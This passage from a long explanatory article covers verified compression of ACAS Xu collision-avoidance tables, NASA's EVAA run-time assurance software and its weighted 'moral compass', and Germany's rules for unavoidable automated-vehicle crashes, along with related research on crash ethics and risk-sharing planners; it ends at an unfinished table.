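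A proved property can also cover very few situations. The bearing range in the example above is about one six-hundredth of a full circle. The ten properties don't require the network to match the table outside the situations they cover, and proving them doesn't establish how an encounter ends. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks", because a network can satisfy them and still give a series of commands that leads to a collision.

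### Following an encounter to its end

Julian and Kochenderfer set out to prove that no series of commands could end in a near collision. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and trained networks on the tables. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible situations into small cells. The turning system needed 74.1 million.
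2. Use a verification program to find every command the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Work out where the two aircraft could be one second later under any of those commands, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until one of them contains a near collision, or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no near collision, no encounter that fits the assumptions can end in one. The turning system passed this test, with a guaranteed separation of at least 1,046 feet. The second step took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

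The proof assumed that the drone turned at exactly the commanded rate and that the other aircraft flew straight at 185 feet per second, slightly slower than the drone's 200. When the researchers allowed small deviations, the proof failed. They then lowered the penalty for an alert, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new version tolerated turn rates that were off by 0.2 degrees per second, but it gave more alerts. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, and when measured positions could be wrong by 5 per cent of the distance. With that position error, the network could command either a strong left or a strong right turn in many cells, and might keep switching between them.

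A failed proof can point to a real weakness, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because the method overestimates, by design, where the aircraft could go. In the climbing system, near collisions became possible when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the other aircraft is just above and the network commands a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier command to climb. The pilot's aircraft passes above the other one, the network now commands a climb, and the delay starts again. The proof succeeded after the researchers added a written rule that prevents a second reversal.

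### Safety nets

A more direct repair is to keep the correct table entry wherever the network gets it wrong. Engineers call this a safety net. Christensen and colleagues built two in August 2026, for versions of the same simplified turning and climbing systems:

1. They trained each network on every grid point, with the best command as the right answer. They held no data back for testing, because the aim was to memorise a finite table.
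2. They ran the finished network on every grid point and compared its command with the table's.
3. They stored each point where the two differed, along with the correct command, in a small lookup table.
4. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks there first. If it finds a stored command, it gives that one. Otherwise, it runs the network.

The networks matched their tables at 99.65 per cent of grid points in the turning system and 97.77 per cent in the climbing system. A lookup table stores corrections for the remaining points, so both systems match their tables at every grid point. A less accurate network would need a larger lookup table for the same result.

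| System | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbing and descending | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, but the simplified tables were already much smaller than that. The safety nets also drop the scores and keep only the best command. A plain list with one byte per grid point could store the same commands in about 2 MiB for the turning system and 35 MiB for the climbing one, less than either safety net. The safety nets are larger mainly because each stored correction takes 210 to 280 bytes. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the climbing system's safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list. They also caution that a safety net for the real ACAS Xu would be far larger, because it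 has about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version.

The guarantee applies to grid points, and aircraft are almost never exactly on one. The simplified turning system has 41 values for the bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 50,000 feet away, that is an error of nearly 4,000 feet to one side. The system gives the nearest grid point's command, but nobody has proved that this command is right for the actual position.

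An earlier safety net, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues published in 2021, came closer to covering the gaps between the table's grid values. They divided the inputs into boxes bounded by those values and used verification programs to check every command the network could give anywhere inside each box. Where they could not prove that the commands agreed with the table, they stored the table's entries for the whole box. This guarantee requires a proof for every box, and there were 304,000 boxes even though the study covered only one vertical situation and one pair of speeds.

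### Exact compression with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and stores any repeated part only once. Suppose an alarm should sound if x and y are both true, or if y and z are both true. A diagram that checks y first can stop if y is false, and otherwise only has to check whether x or z is true. This works for the ACAS Xu tables because large groups of neighbouring states share a command.

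1. The researchers numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary. A state takes 30 bits. They used a code in which neighbouring values differ by a single bit, so that similar states would share more of the diagram.
2. For each of the five commands, they built a diagram that answers whether the table gives that command in a particular state.
3. They had a program rearrange the order of the questions. For one table, this cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.
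4. They left out the largest of the five diagrams, since its command applies whenever the other four do not.
5. They converted the result into ordinary program code and checked it against every entry in the table.

The finished programs take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or about 12 MB for all five, compared with 4.7 GB for the original tables. Part of that saving comes from dropping the scores, but a list with one byte per state would still take about 90 MB per table, 30 to 50 times as much as the diagrams. On a desktop computer, the diagrams took 0.45 microseconds on average to find a command, compared with 1.6 for the networks. On four small onboard computers, the diagrams were 25 to 70 times faster than the networks.

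The researchers can check a property of a diagram without the special solver that a network requires. They build one diagram for the states the property covers and another for the forbidden commands, then combine both with the diagram of the table. If the result is empty, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, the result lists the counterexamples.

When they checked the ten standard properties this way, four failed on at least one of the five tables. The counterexamples were in the original tables too, so the compression had not caused them. The checks may not exactly match the original properties, because Katz and colleagues worded two of the four as limits on a score, which the diagrams do not store, and intended the other two for a single network each. Even so, the result raises a problem of validation. If a table breaks a property that engineers thought obvious, either the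 property is too simple or the table is wrong, and copying the table perfectly would not show which.

Dropping the scores also has a drawback in flight. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them before it chooses a command, which the diagrams cannot do. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest score would add about 15 bits to each state and make the diagrams much larger. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu also weights the scores by how likely each state is, as the airliner prototype does, so the scores matter even with a single intruder. Both the diagrams and the new safety nets would need to store more to replace the table fully.

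### A standard still in draft

Aviation regulators have no finished standard for approving a network like this. The usual process requires developers to trace each piece of software to a written requirement, and developers cannot do this for a network's weights. A wrong collision-avoidance command could be catastrophic, and according to Christensen and colleagues, developers have fitted some machine-learning systems into the existing process, but only where a failure would have limited consequences.

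In draft guidance, the European regulator asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a network could perform on inputs it has not seen, but concedes that the statistical limits available for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net satisfies the requirement by checking every grid point, which leaves no unseen inputs. This works only because the system rounds every situation to a grid point and a complete table of right answers exists.

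EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing the industry standard, which they call ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due by the end of June 2027, as is a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, where there is no table of right answers to check a network against.

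## NASA's software for choosing between dangers in flight

An aircraft can use a controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a neural network, if a simpler program can overrule it when danger is close. Engineers call this run-time assurance. In the mid-2010s NASA began extending it from one danger to several. Two safety programs can then select opposite manoeuvres at once, and the software has to give one of them control. NASA's design chooses using numerical weights for different kinds of harm, and a regulator can replace these weights.

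### How run-time assurance works

A run-time assurance system has four basic parts:

- The untrusted controller flies the mission. It can be a neural network, an autopilot or a human pilot.
- The monitor continually checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit.
- The recovery function flies a simple, verified manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe.
- The switch connects either the controller or the recovery function to the flight controls.

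Auto GCAS has this structure, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the approach to a 1998 proposal and to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who wrote of using "simplicity to control complexity".

With run-time assurance, engineers have to verify only the simple parts. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to complete even 100 billion hours. Run-time assurance also lets engineers change the controller later without verifying the safety system again.

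The monitor has to act while a recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can save. At that speed, 44.7 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 44.7² / (2 × 10), or about 100 metres, to stop. If the sensors, monitor and switch take 0.2 seconds between them, the car travels another 9 metres before it starts to brake. The monitor therefore has to act at least 109 metres from the wall.

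This threshold is reliable only if the model used to calculate it is accurate. On a wet road where the car brakes half as hard, it needs about 200 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 109 metres would act much too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model.

### A separate monitor for each danger

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), mainly for unpiloted aircraft. Mark Skoog, who had worked on Auto GCAS, led the research. EVAA has separate monitors for dangers including terrain, other aircraft, obstacles and forbidden airspace. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes how a monitor requests a manoeuvre and a program called a coupler translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing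 autopilot.

Skoog gave two reasons for separate monitors in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). One monitor covering every danger would become as complex and hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system. Pilots also check dangers one at a time, for example looking first at the ground and then for traffic. Separate monitors can still share code. EVAA used the same collision avoidance code for terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace, and Skoog thought the team could add weather to the simulator version in less than four weeks.

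However, simple monitors can interact in complicated ways. Six monitors form 15 pairs that could conflict, and verifying each monitor separately does not verify any of the pairs. According to Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, one aim of NASA's first version was to see how monitors would interact if nobody had designed them to work together.

EVAA also has a forced-landing function for decisions like Sullenberger's to land on the Hudson River, which Hook and Skoog's slides mention beside it. The early version relied on map data stored before the flight. A second switch keeps the other monitors working in an emergency, so they still protect a drone from terrain and traffic as it glides towards a field. The terrain monitor must then allow the touchdown, much as it must when a light aircraft lands away from a runway.

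NASA reports that in rural and wilderness areas, the function was at least as safe as a human pilot who had the aircraft in sight. Most of the ground there is empty, so this is weak evidence for how the function would perform over a city, where Sullenberger had to choose where to land.

### How the "moral compass" chooses

Each monitor estimates the consequence of not getting control, using weights from the "rules of behavior", a replaceable part of the software. A selector that NASA calls the "moral compass" then gives control to the monitor whose estimated consequence is most severe. Skoog compares this to a driver who sees a cat in the road beside a cliff, where running over the cat is bad but driving off the cliff is worse.

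Here is an invented example. A drone is flying up a valley towards an empty ridge. A light aircraft with two people on board is to its right, and there is a campsite below to its left. Suppose that each monitor multiplies the probability of harm by the number of deaths or aircraft lost and by a weight. Losing the drone has a weight of 1, and a death has a weight of 1,000. The traffic monitor estimates a 0.2 per cent chance of a collision that kills two people, so its consequence is

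0.002 × 2 × 1,000 = 4

The last two columns show what happens when the regulator changes one weight.

| Monitor | Requested manoeuvre | Harm if it does not get control | Original weights | Deaths on the ground count double | Every death counts as 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Turn right | 90% chance of losing the drone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Traffic | Turn left | 0.2% chance of killing two people | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
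| People below | Fly straight on | 0.3% chance of killing one person | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| **Action** | | | **Turn left** | **Fly straight on** | **Turn right** |

With the original weights, the drone avoids the light aircraft by turning left over the campsite. If a regulator doubled the weight for people on the ground, who did not choose to fly, the drone would fly straight on and probably crash into the empty ridge. If the regulator instead reduced the weight of every death to 200, the drone would save itself by turning right, towards the light aircraft.

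Choosing the monitor with the highest consequence can lead to a poor manoeuvre. Suppose the drone endangers the campers only if it turns left and the people in the light aircraft only if it turns right. With the original weights, the left turn has an expected total consequence of 3.9 (0.9 + 3), while flying straight on has one of only 0.9. The selector still chooses the left turn because it compares the consequences of refusing each monitor instead of the total consequences of each manoeuvre.

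NASA may have allowed for this. Skoog's diagram of the second version has an input labelled "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that monitors could also rule out manoeuvres. In the example, the traffic monitor would rule out the right turn and the people monitor would rule out the left turn. The drone would then fly straight on, even with the original weights.

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* also describes the priorities as a fixed order: human safety first, then property, then the mission. EVAA may therefore let an unpiloted aircraft crash to avoid a piloted one. Giving deaths a very large weight produces nearly the same result, but a strict order would sacrifice the drone to avoid even the smallest chance of a death. A drone that followed such an order literally could never take off, since every flight poses some risk to people below.

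EVAA avoids this problem because a monitor requests control only when the danger it watches for is close. The monitors' thresholds therefore also affect the balance between protecting lives and completing the mission, so a regulator who sets only the weights determines only part of that balance.

### Rules from a regulator and trust from tests

Skoog emphasised that EVAA does not dictate the weights, because people judge consequences differently. The regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, should supply the weights. The rules could also change during a flight. The interviewer, Graham Warwick, imagined a delivery drone crossing from open country into the airspace over Tulsa, Oklahoma, and switching to the city's rules on noise and privacy.

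Skoog said such an aircraft could earn trust the way a child does. Parents hold a toddler's hand to cross the street, much as a pilot controls today's drones over a radio link. Years later they hand over the car keys, because the child has shown that they know the rules and will follow them. Skoog wanted to test the aircraft in many hazardous situations, in simulation and in flight, until the data showed that people could trust it to follow the rules as much as they trust a human.

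Such tests can verify that the software applies its weights correctly, but not that the weights are well chosen, because an aircraft with badly chosen weights would still pass if it followed them.

### What NASA tested

Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a set of slides from 2016, describes a plan for a demonstration in early 2018 in which a drone would fly part of an emergency response mission with no radio link and no safety pilot. Flight tests of the first version of the software, on a small drone, began in May 2017. In one test, control passed between the program following the route, the airspace monitor and the ground-avoidance monitor, near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The test showed that the switching could work in flight, but the conflict was between an airspace limit and the drone's safety, so it did not test a choice between the drone and people's lives.

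The next phase was Resilient Autonomy, a joint project with the FAA and the US Department of Defense. In 2019, according to NASA, the team began testing the improved ground monitor on a Lancair, a light aircraft. The team planned to test EVAA on the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically, and to develop the software in four builds:

1. EVAA reads the sensors but does not control the aircraft.
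2. It flies an avoidance manoeuvre when an operator presses a switch.
3. It adds the terrain and traffic monitors, which can start a manoeuvre themselves.
4. It adds the forced-landing function, airspace limits, route replanning and other monitors.

The team was about to flight-test the second build when California issued its stay-at-home order in 2020. The engineers moved to simulators in their homes, with EVAA running on its flight hardware. NASA reports that the pandemic prevented the team from completing the flight tests, so the evidence for the full set of monitors comes mainly from simulation.

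NASA found that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions in the simulator at a rate far above the standards then being considered for small drones, but it gave no figure. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's own report, says EVAA resolves conflicts between simultaneous hazards in ways that "could exceed human capabilities". That claim is hard to judge without the number of conflicts, the weights and the outcomes.

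The project has ended, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing*. Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reports that several other agencies received the software for possible use on military and civil aircraft. Related research has continued. JPL's *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture’s (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022) describes work on showing people what EVAA plans to do. Ancel (2024) describes a different NASA safety system, which deals with a hazard at each of several points on a drone's route and then lets the flight continue.

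### The ASTM standard

EVAA also influenced ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance from ASTM International. Skoog's team shared its findings with the working group that wrote the first edition, published in 2017. Hook and Skoog say that ASTM set up the group to capture the EVAA concept. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, say that later papers on EVAA influenced its requirements for systems with several monitors.

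The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) covers drones of every size, and developers may also apply parts of it to piloted aircraft. The untrusted controller can be commercial software not developed to aviation standards, but the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the controller's task requires. They need the strictest verification if a controller failure could be catastrophic.

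Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a test of whether the monitors and recovery functions cover enough situations. In all conditions where the controller operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation in those conditions.

The standard requires designers of systems with several monitors to specify clear logic for choosing between them, but it does not prescribe that logic. The 2017 edition advised designers to consider the aircraft's state, the relative outcomes and how long each recovery takes. A designer could use a fixed order, something like the "moral compass", or another method. Nagarajan and colleagues still list the choice between monitors as a problem for further research.

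### Who sets the weights

If regulators do not supply weights, the designer chooses them and may have an interest in the result. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, at NASA's Langley Research Center, call this kind of problem moral hazard, in which someone takes undue risks because others will suffer the consequences. The owner of an autonomous system can shift risk to other people by using it without accepting full responsibility for its failures. In the valley example, the delivery company benefits if the drone survives, while the campers bear the risk and gain nothing.

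A regulator has less to gain from giving deaths a low weight, but it would have to defend the number publicly. It might also face legal limits, such as Germany's restrictions on weighing one life against another in automated driving.

### Putting lives and property on one scale

The weight given to a death, relative to the loss of the drone, implies a dollar value for a life. If the drone in the example costs $50,000, a weight of 1,000 implies a value of $50 million, and a weight of 200 implies $10 million. If the company switches to a $500,000 drone and keeps the $10 million value, the weight falls to 20. The software would then accept ten times as much risk to people to save the drone, even though the company had not lowered the value it places on a life.

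Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, proposes an "ethical ordering" that avoids such prices. In Flying's *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?*, he ranks human life first, then animal life, then property. An aircraft that has to land beside a school, in a field full of animals or on an empty road would choose the road. The ordering is enough here because each landing risks a different kind of harm. It doesn't settle the choice between a 0.2 per cent chance of killing two people and a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one, because both are risks to human life. To compare them, the designer has to multiply the number of deaths by their probability or find another rule.

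Luuk van Dijk, founder of the Swiss company Daedalean, objects to designing a system that has to choose whom to kill every time it lands. A machine can instead keep an emergency plan ready throughout the flight. Similarly, a designer who strictly follows the ASTM standard should keep the drone out of a valley where no manoeuvre is safe. These precautions would make such conflicts rarer, but the software would still need a way to choose between dangers if a motor failed or a light aircraft appeared unexpectedly.

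### When a monitor is wrong

An error in a probability can change the action, just as a weight can. Suppose the true chance of a collision in the valley is 0.1 per cent, not 0.2. With the original weights, the traffic monitor's consequence should be 2 instead of 4. The people monitor, at 3, should then have control, and the drone should fly straight on instead of turning over the campsite. A regulator would not find this error by reading the weights. It would also be hard to find by testing, since 1,000 such encounters would produce an average of about one collision at the lower probability and two at the higher.

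Errors in how EVAA's ground monitor predicts an aircraft's path reduce the share of collisions it prevents. In the University of Tulsa's simulations of a Cessna 172, Hook and colleagues found that the monitor's predictions were less accurate in left turns. It prevented 96.61 per cent of collisions when it chose a climbing left turn and 98.78 per cent when it chose a climbing right turn, so failures were almost three times as common to the left. The monitor's terrain map also had errors, but its designers had biased them towards caution, so the map typically placed the ground about 15 feet too high.

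That caution is useful when terrain is the only danger, but it can cause harm when monitors compete. The same ground monitor would have intervened about twice an hour in ordinary Cessna flights, mostly without need. The terrain monitor would normally have a high consequence in a piloted aircraft because hitting the ground can kill everyone on board. A false terrain alarm could then take control from a traffic monitor that was responding to a real aircraft.

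To guard against faulty monitors, EVAA compares independent measurements with how the aircraft should be moving, and it checks the monitors' health and whether they stay active for too long. These checks can catch a broken sensor or a stuck monitor, but they would probably miss a working monitor that estimates a risk at 0.2 per cent when the true figure is 0.1 per cent.

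## Germany's rules for crashes that cannot be avoided

NASA left the weights in its "moral compass" for a regulator to supply. Germany has regulated the same kind of choice for cars, first through an ethics commission's rules in 2017 and then through a 2021 law. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) describe the law as the first national framework for vehicles that need no driver within approved areas. Both the rules and the law set out which considerations come first and which must not count at all, but they contain no numerical weights and leave the rest to the manufacturers.

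### What the ethics commission decided

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of its 20 rules deal with unavoidable crashes.

Rule 7 puts human life above property and animals. The members had doubts even about this rule, because damage to property such as a road tanker or a city's power grid can lead to injuries. They adopted it anyway because it was technically feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

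Rule 8 concerns a choice between one human life and another. The commission concluded that nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Its reasoning depends on the distinction in German criminal law between unlawfulness and culpability. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand for every situation of a certain type. If the court excuses the driver, the excuse applies only to that person and is not an instruction for programmers to follow.

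The commission gave the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff to one side. A driver can choose whether to go over the cliff to avoid the children. If a programmer has already made that choice, even correctly, the person in the car no longer decides about their own life. The commission also feared a paternalistic state that prescribed the right answer. It suggested that an independent public agency study accidents and collect the lessons.

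This is a good argument that no program for such cases can be beyond criticism. But if developers write no rule for the car on the hillside, its ordinary braking software will still control it. The car will probably brake in lane and may hit the children, and the developers can foresee that too.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not, under the rule, sacrifice people who do not.

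The commission reconciled the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce the number of injuries by considering when the decision is made. Before a journey, nobody knows who the victims will be, so programming that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest, including those who later die, much like compulsory vaccination. Once particular people are in danger, nobody may sacrifice one of them to rescue the others. The commission was following a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, because the law would have treated innocent people as mere instruments.

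The condition that everyone benefits equally is hard to meet. If the software always chose the crash with the fewest victims, people who travel in full minibuses would benefit more than people who cycle alone.

The members could not agree about one case, in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. They thought it might be reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people die, but they recommended further study. Developers would probably want guidance on this case more than on any other.

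### What became law

The clause on unavoidable crashes comes from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, which parliament passed with few changes. A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
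- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives them no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

The second requirement comes from rule 7 and the third from rule 9. The law omits the ban on offsetting victims against one another, the qualified permission to reduce the number of injuries, and the protection of uninvolved people. It therefore doesn't settle whether a car may steer towards one person to spare three.

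In its explanatory notes, the German government argued that trying to settle individual dilemmas in advance would always leave gaps, and that a general rule was a better framework for programming parameters. The commission had considered the same variety of situations but concluded that a general program could not handle them adequately.

Engineers can verify that a written rule does not use age or gender as an input, but this is harder for a learned system. If a network recognised adults more reliably than children, the car would brake later for children, even though nobody had programmed a preference.

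### Deliberate programming and reflex

Rule 8 treats a driver's emergency act and a programmer's decision as morally different. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar argument in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016). People may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second, but programmers have time to get the decision right and therefore bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids added that the decision is collective, since many people and organisations can discuss it long before any accident, whereas a driver must decide alone and immediately. The decision is also repeated, because every car with the same software responds in the same way. A manufacturer whose software swerves towards a cyclist has therefore in effect adopted a policy towards cyclists, rather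 than made a single mistake as a driver would.

Critics reply that true dilemmas are rare and their outcomes uncertain. The commission conceded that no vehicle could yet assess the results of a crash as reliably as the textbook cases assume, and Nyholm and Smids also emphasise this uncertainty. When outcomes are uncertain, the question becomes how much risk the car should place on each person, rather than whom it should hit. Lin's point still holds, because someone still answers that question deliberately and in advance.

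Another reply is that ordinary driving involves the same kind of choice. The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, points out that a car's braking and following distances determine who bears more risk. If a car gives a cyclist 20 centimetres more room while passing, its occupants are 20 centimetres closer to an oncoming truck. The engineer who sets the passing distance makes this choice for every such encounter, and together these encounters probably affect more people than the rare dilemmas do.

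A company that uses a learned policy still makes the choice. If the drivers in its training recordings passed close to cyclists, the car will probably do the same. The company picked those recordings and decided that the result was good enough to sell, even though no engineer set the passing distance.

Planning also shapes human reflexes. Driving instructors teach learners to brake for a small animal rather than swerve, and airlines drill their crews in emergency procedures. This training, too, is deliberate, collective and repeated. However, two drivers with the same instructor may still react differently, while two cars with the same software and sensor readings will react the same way.

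### The Moral Machine

If the decision is collective, the public might reasonably have a say in it. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported what visitors to a website thought a driverless car should do when its brakes failed. Each dilemma had two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and different characters died in each. Visitors usually judged 13 dilemmas in a session. The researchers varied nine factors:

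- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- male or female
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

The website generated the combinations at random, so the researchers could estimate each factor's effect separately. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were much weaker.

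Countries fell into three broad groups. A mostly Asian group had a weaker preference for sparing the young, and a group that included much of Latin America had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. A manufacturer that followed these results would have to sell different software in different countries.

The preference for humans over pets is consistent with German law, but the preference for the young conflicts with it, since a car that favoured the young would have to weight lives by age. The commission could not agree on the question raised by the preference for saving more lives.

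There are good reasons not to turn these preferences into policy. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so they did not represent the public. The dilemmas also presented outcomes as certain and included details such as a person's social status, and a car's sensors can supply neither. Visitors also had to choose between two groups. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could choose equal treatment, most wanted the car to ignore age, gender and status.

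Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer. Visitors to the website tended to spare people of high status over homeless people, and that would not be a fair rule even if most people supported it. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know which of their rules the public is likely to reject, but they did not propose deciding policy by vote.

In their 2025 book on the subject, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair take a middle position that combines public opinion with moral theory and human rights. Hölzer (2025), reviewing the book in *Enter Technico*, accepts much of this but objects that idealised dilemmas are a poor basis for technical rules. He also thinks Paulo and Kirchmair rely too much on the industry's promises, since a car that drives itself well in one environment may not do so in another. He recommends that cars brake by default in a crash rather than swerve.

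### Rules in order of priority

The German law ranks human life above other interests, and a programmer can write such a ranking directly in code. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did so.

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores how badly a possible outcome violates it. For a speed limit, the score could be how long the car stays above the limit. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. A score of zero means the car complied fully. The developers then rank the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

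When every rule has its own rank, the car compares outcomes by the top rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Developers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. For example, a regulator might rank avoiding collisions first and let manufacturers decide whether keeping well clear of a parked car matters more than staying in lane.

Censi and colleagues tested how the ranking affects an unavoidable collision. They gave a car's planning software false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². On these figures, it would still be travelling at about 4 m/s (15 km/h) when it hit the vehicle in its own lane.

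With one rule covering all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault priority over avoiding those that someone else had caused. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. That may be fair to the driver in the opposite lane, who had done nothing wrong, but it also suits a manufacturer worried about liability.

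NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. The team estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They argued that priorities about safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public discussion, not from engineers.

### Spreading the risk

When rules are ranked, a lower rule counts only if the higher ones are tied. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) instead use a weighted sum, so a large gain on one principle can outweigh a small loss on another.

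Their software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. It leaves out property damage, age and gender. The software then calculates

J_risk = w_B(J_B − J_R) + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M

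J_B is the average risk to all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it is zero when everyone bears the same risk. J_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, such as by breaking a traffic rule. The w terms are weights. The software also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it takes a path above that limit only if every other path exceeds it too. A car would therefore stay behind a cyclist if the risk of overtaking were above the limit.

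Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the risk to the car's own occupants, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car stayed similar. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners did similar harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. They also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

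The planner's developers used equal weights as an example and left the real values, including the maximum acceptable risk, to a future social consensus. The planner makes the moral trade-offs explicit without settling them, much like NASA's software.

The planner also estimates every risk from the car's own data. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that a driver cannot predict what an automated car in their blind spot will do, even if that car can detect everything around it. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that also estimates the risk from the point of view of each of the other road users. Compared with a planner that used only the car's point of view, it raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A planner that ignored the car's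 point of view produced the highest overall risk, because it put too much risk on the car.

### One emergency, two answers

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that has one occupant and might not stop in time. If the car brakes in its lane, the occupant is safe, but the car has a 20 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5. The cyclist's risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the car also steers towards a parked truck, the chance of hitting the cyclist falls to 11 per cent, but the car has a 27.5 per cent chance of hitting the truck, with a harm to the occupant of 0.2. Each person's risk is then 0.055.

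| Action | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Average risk | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
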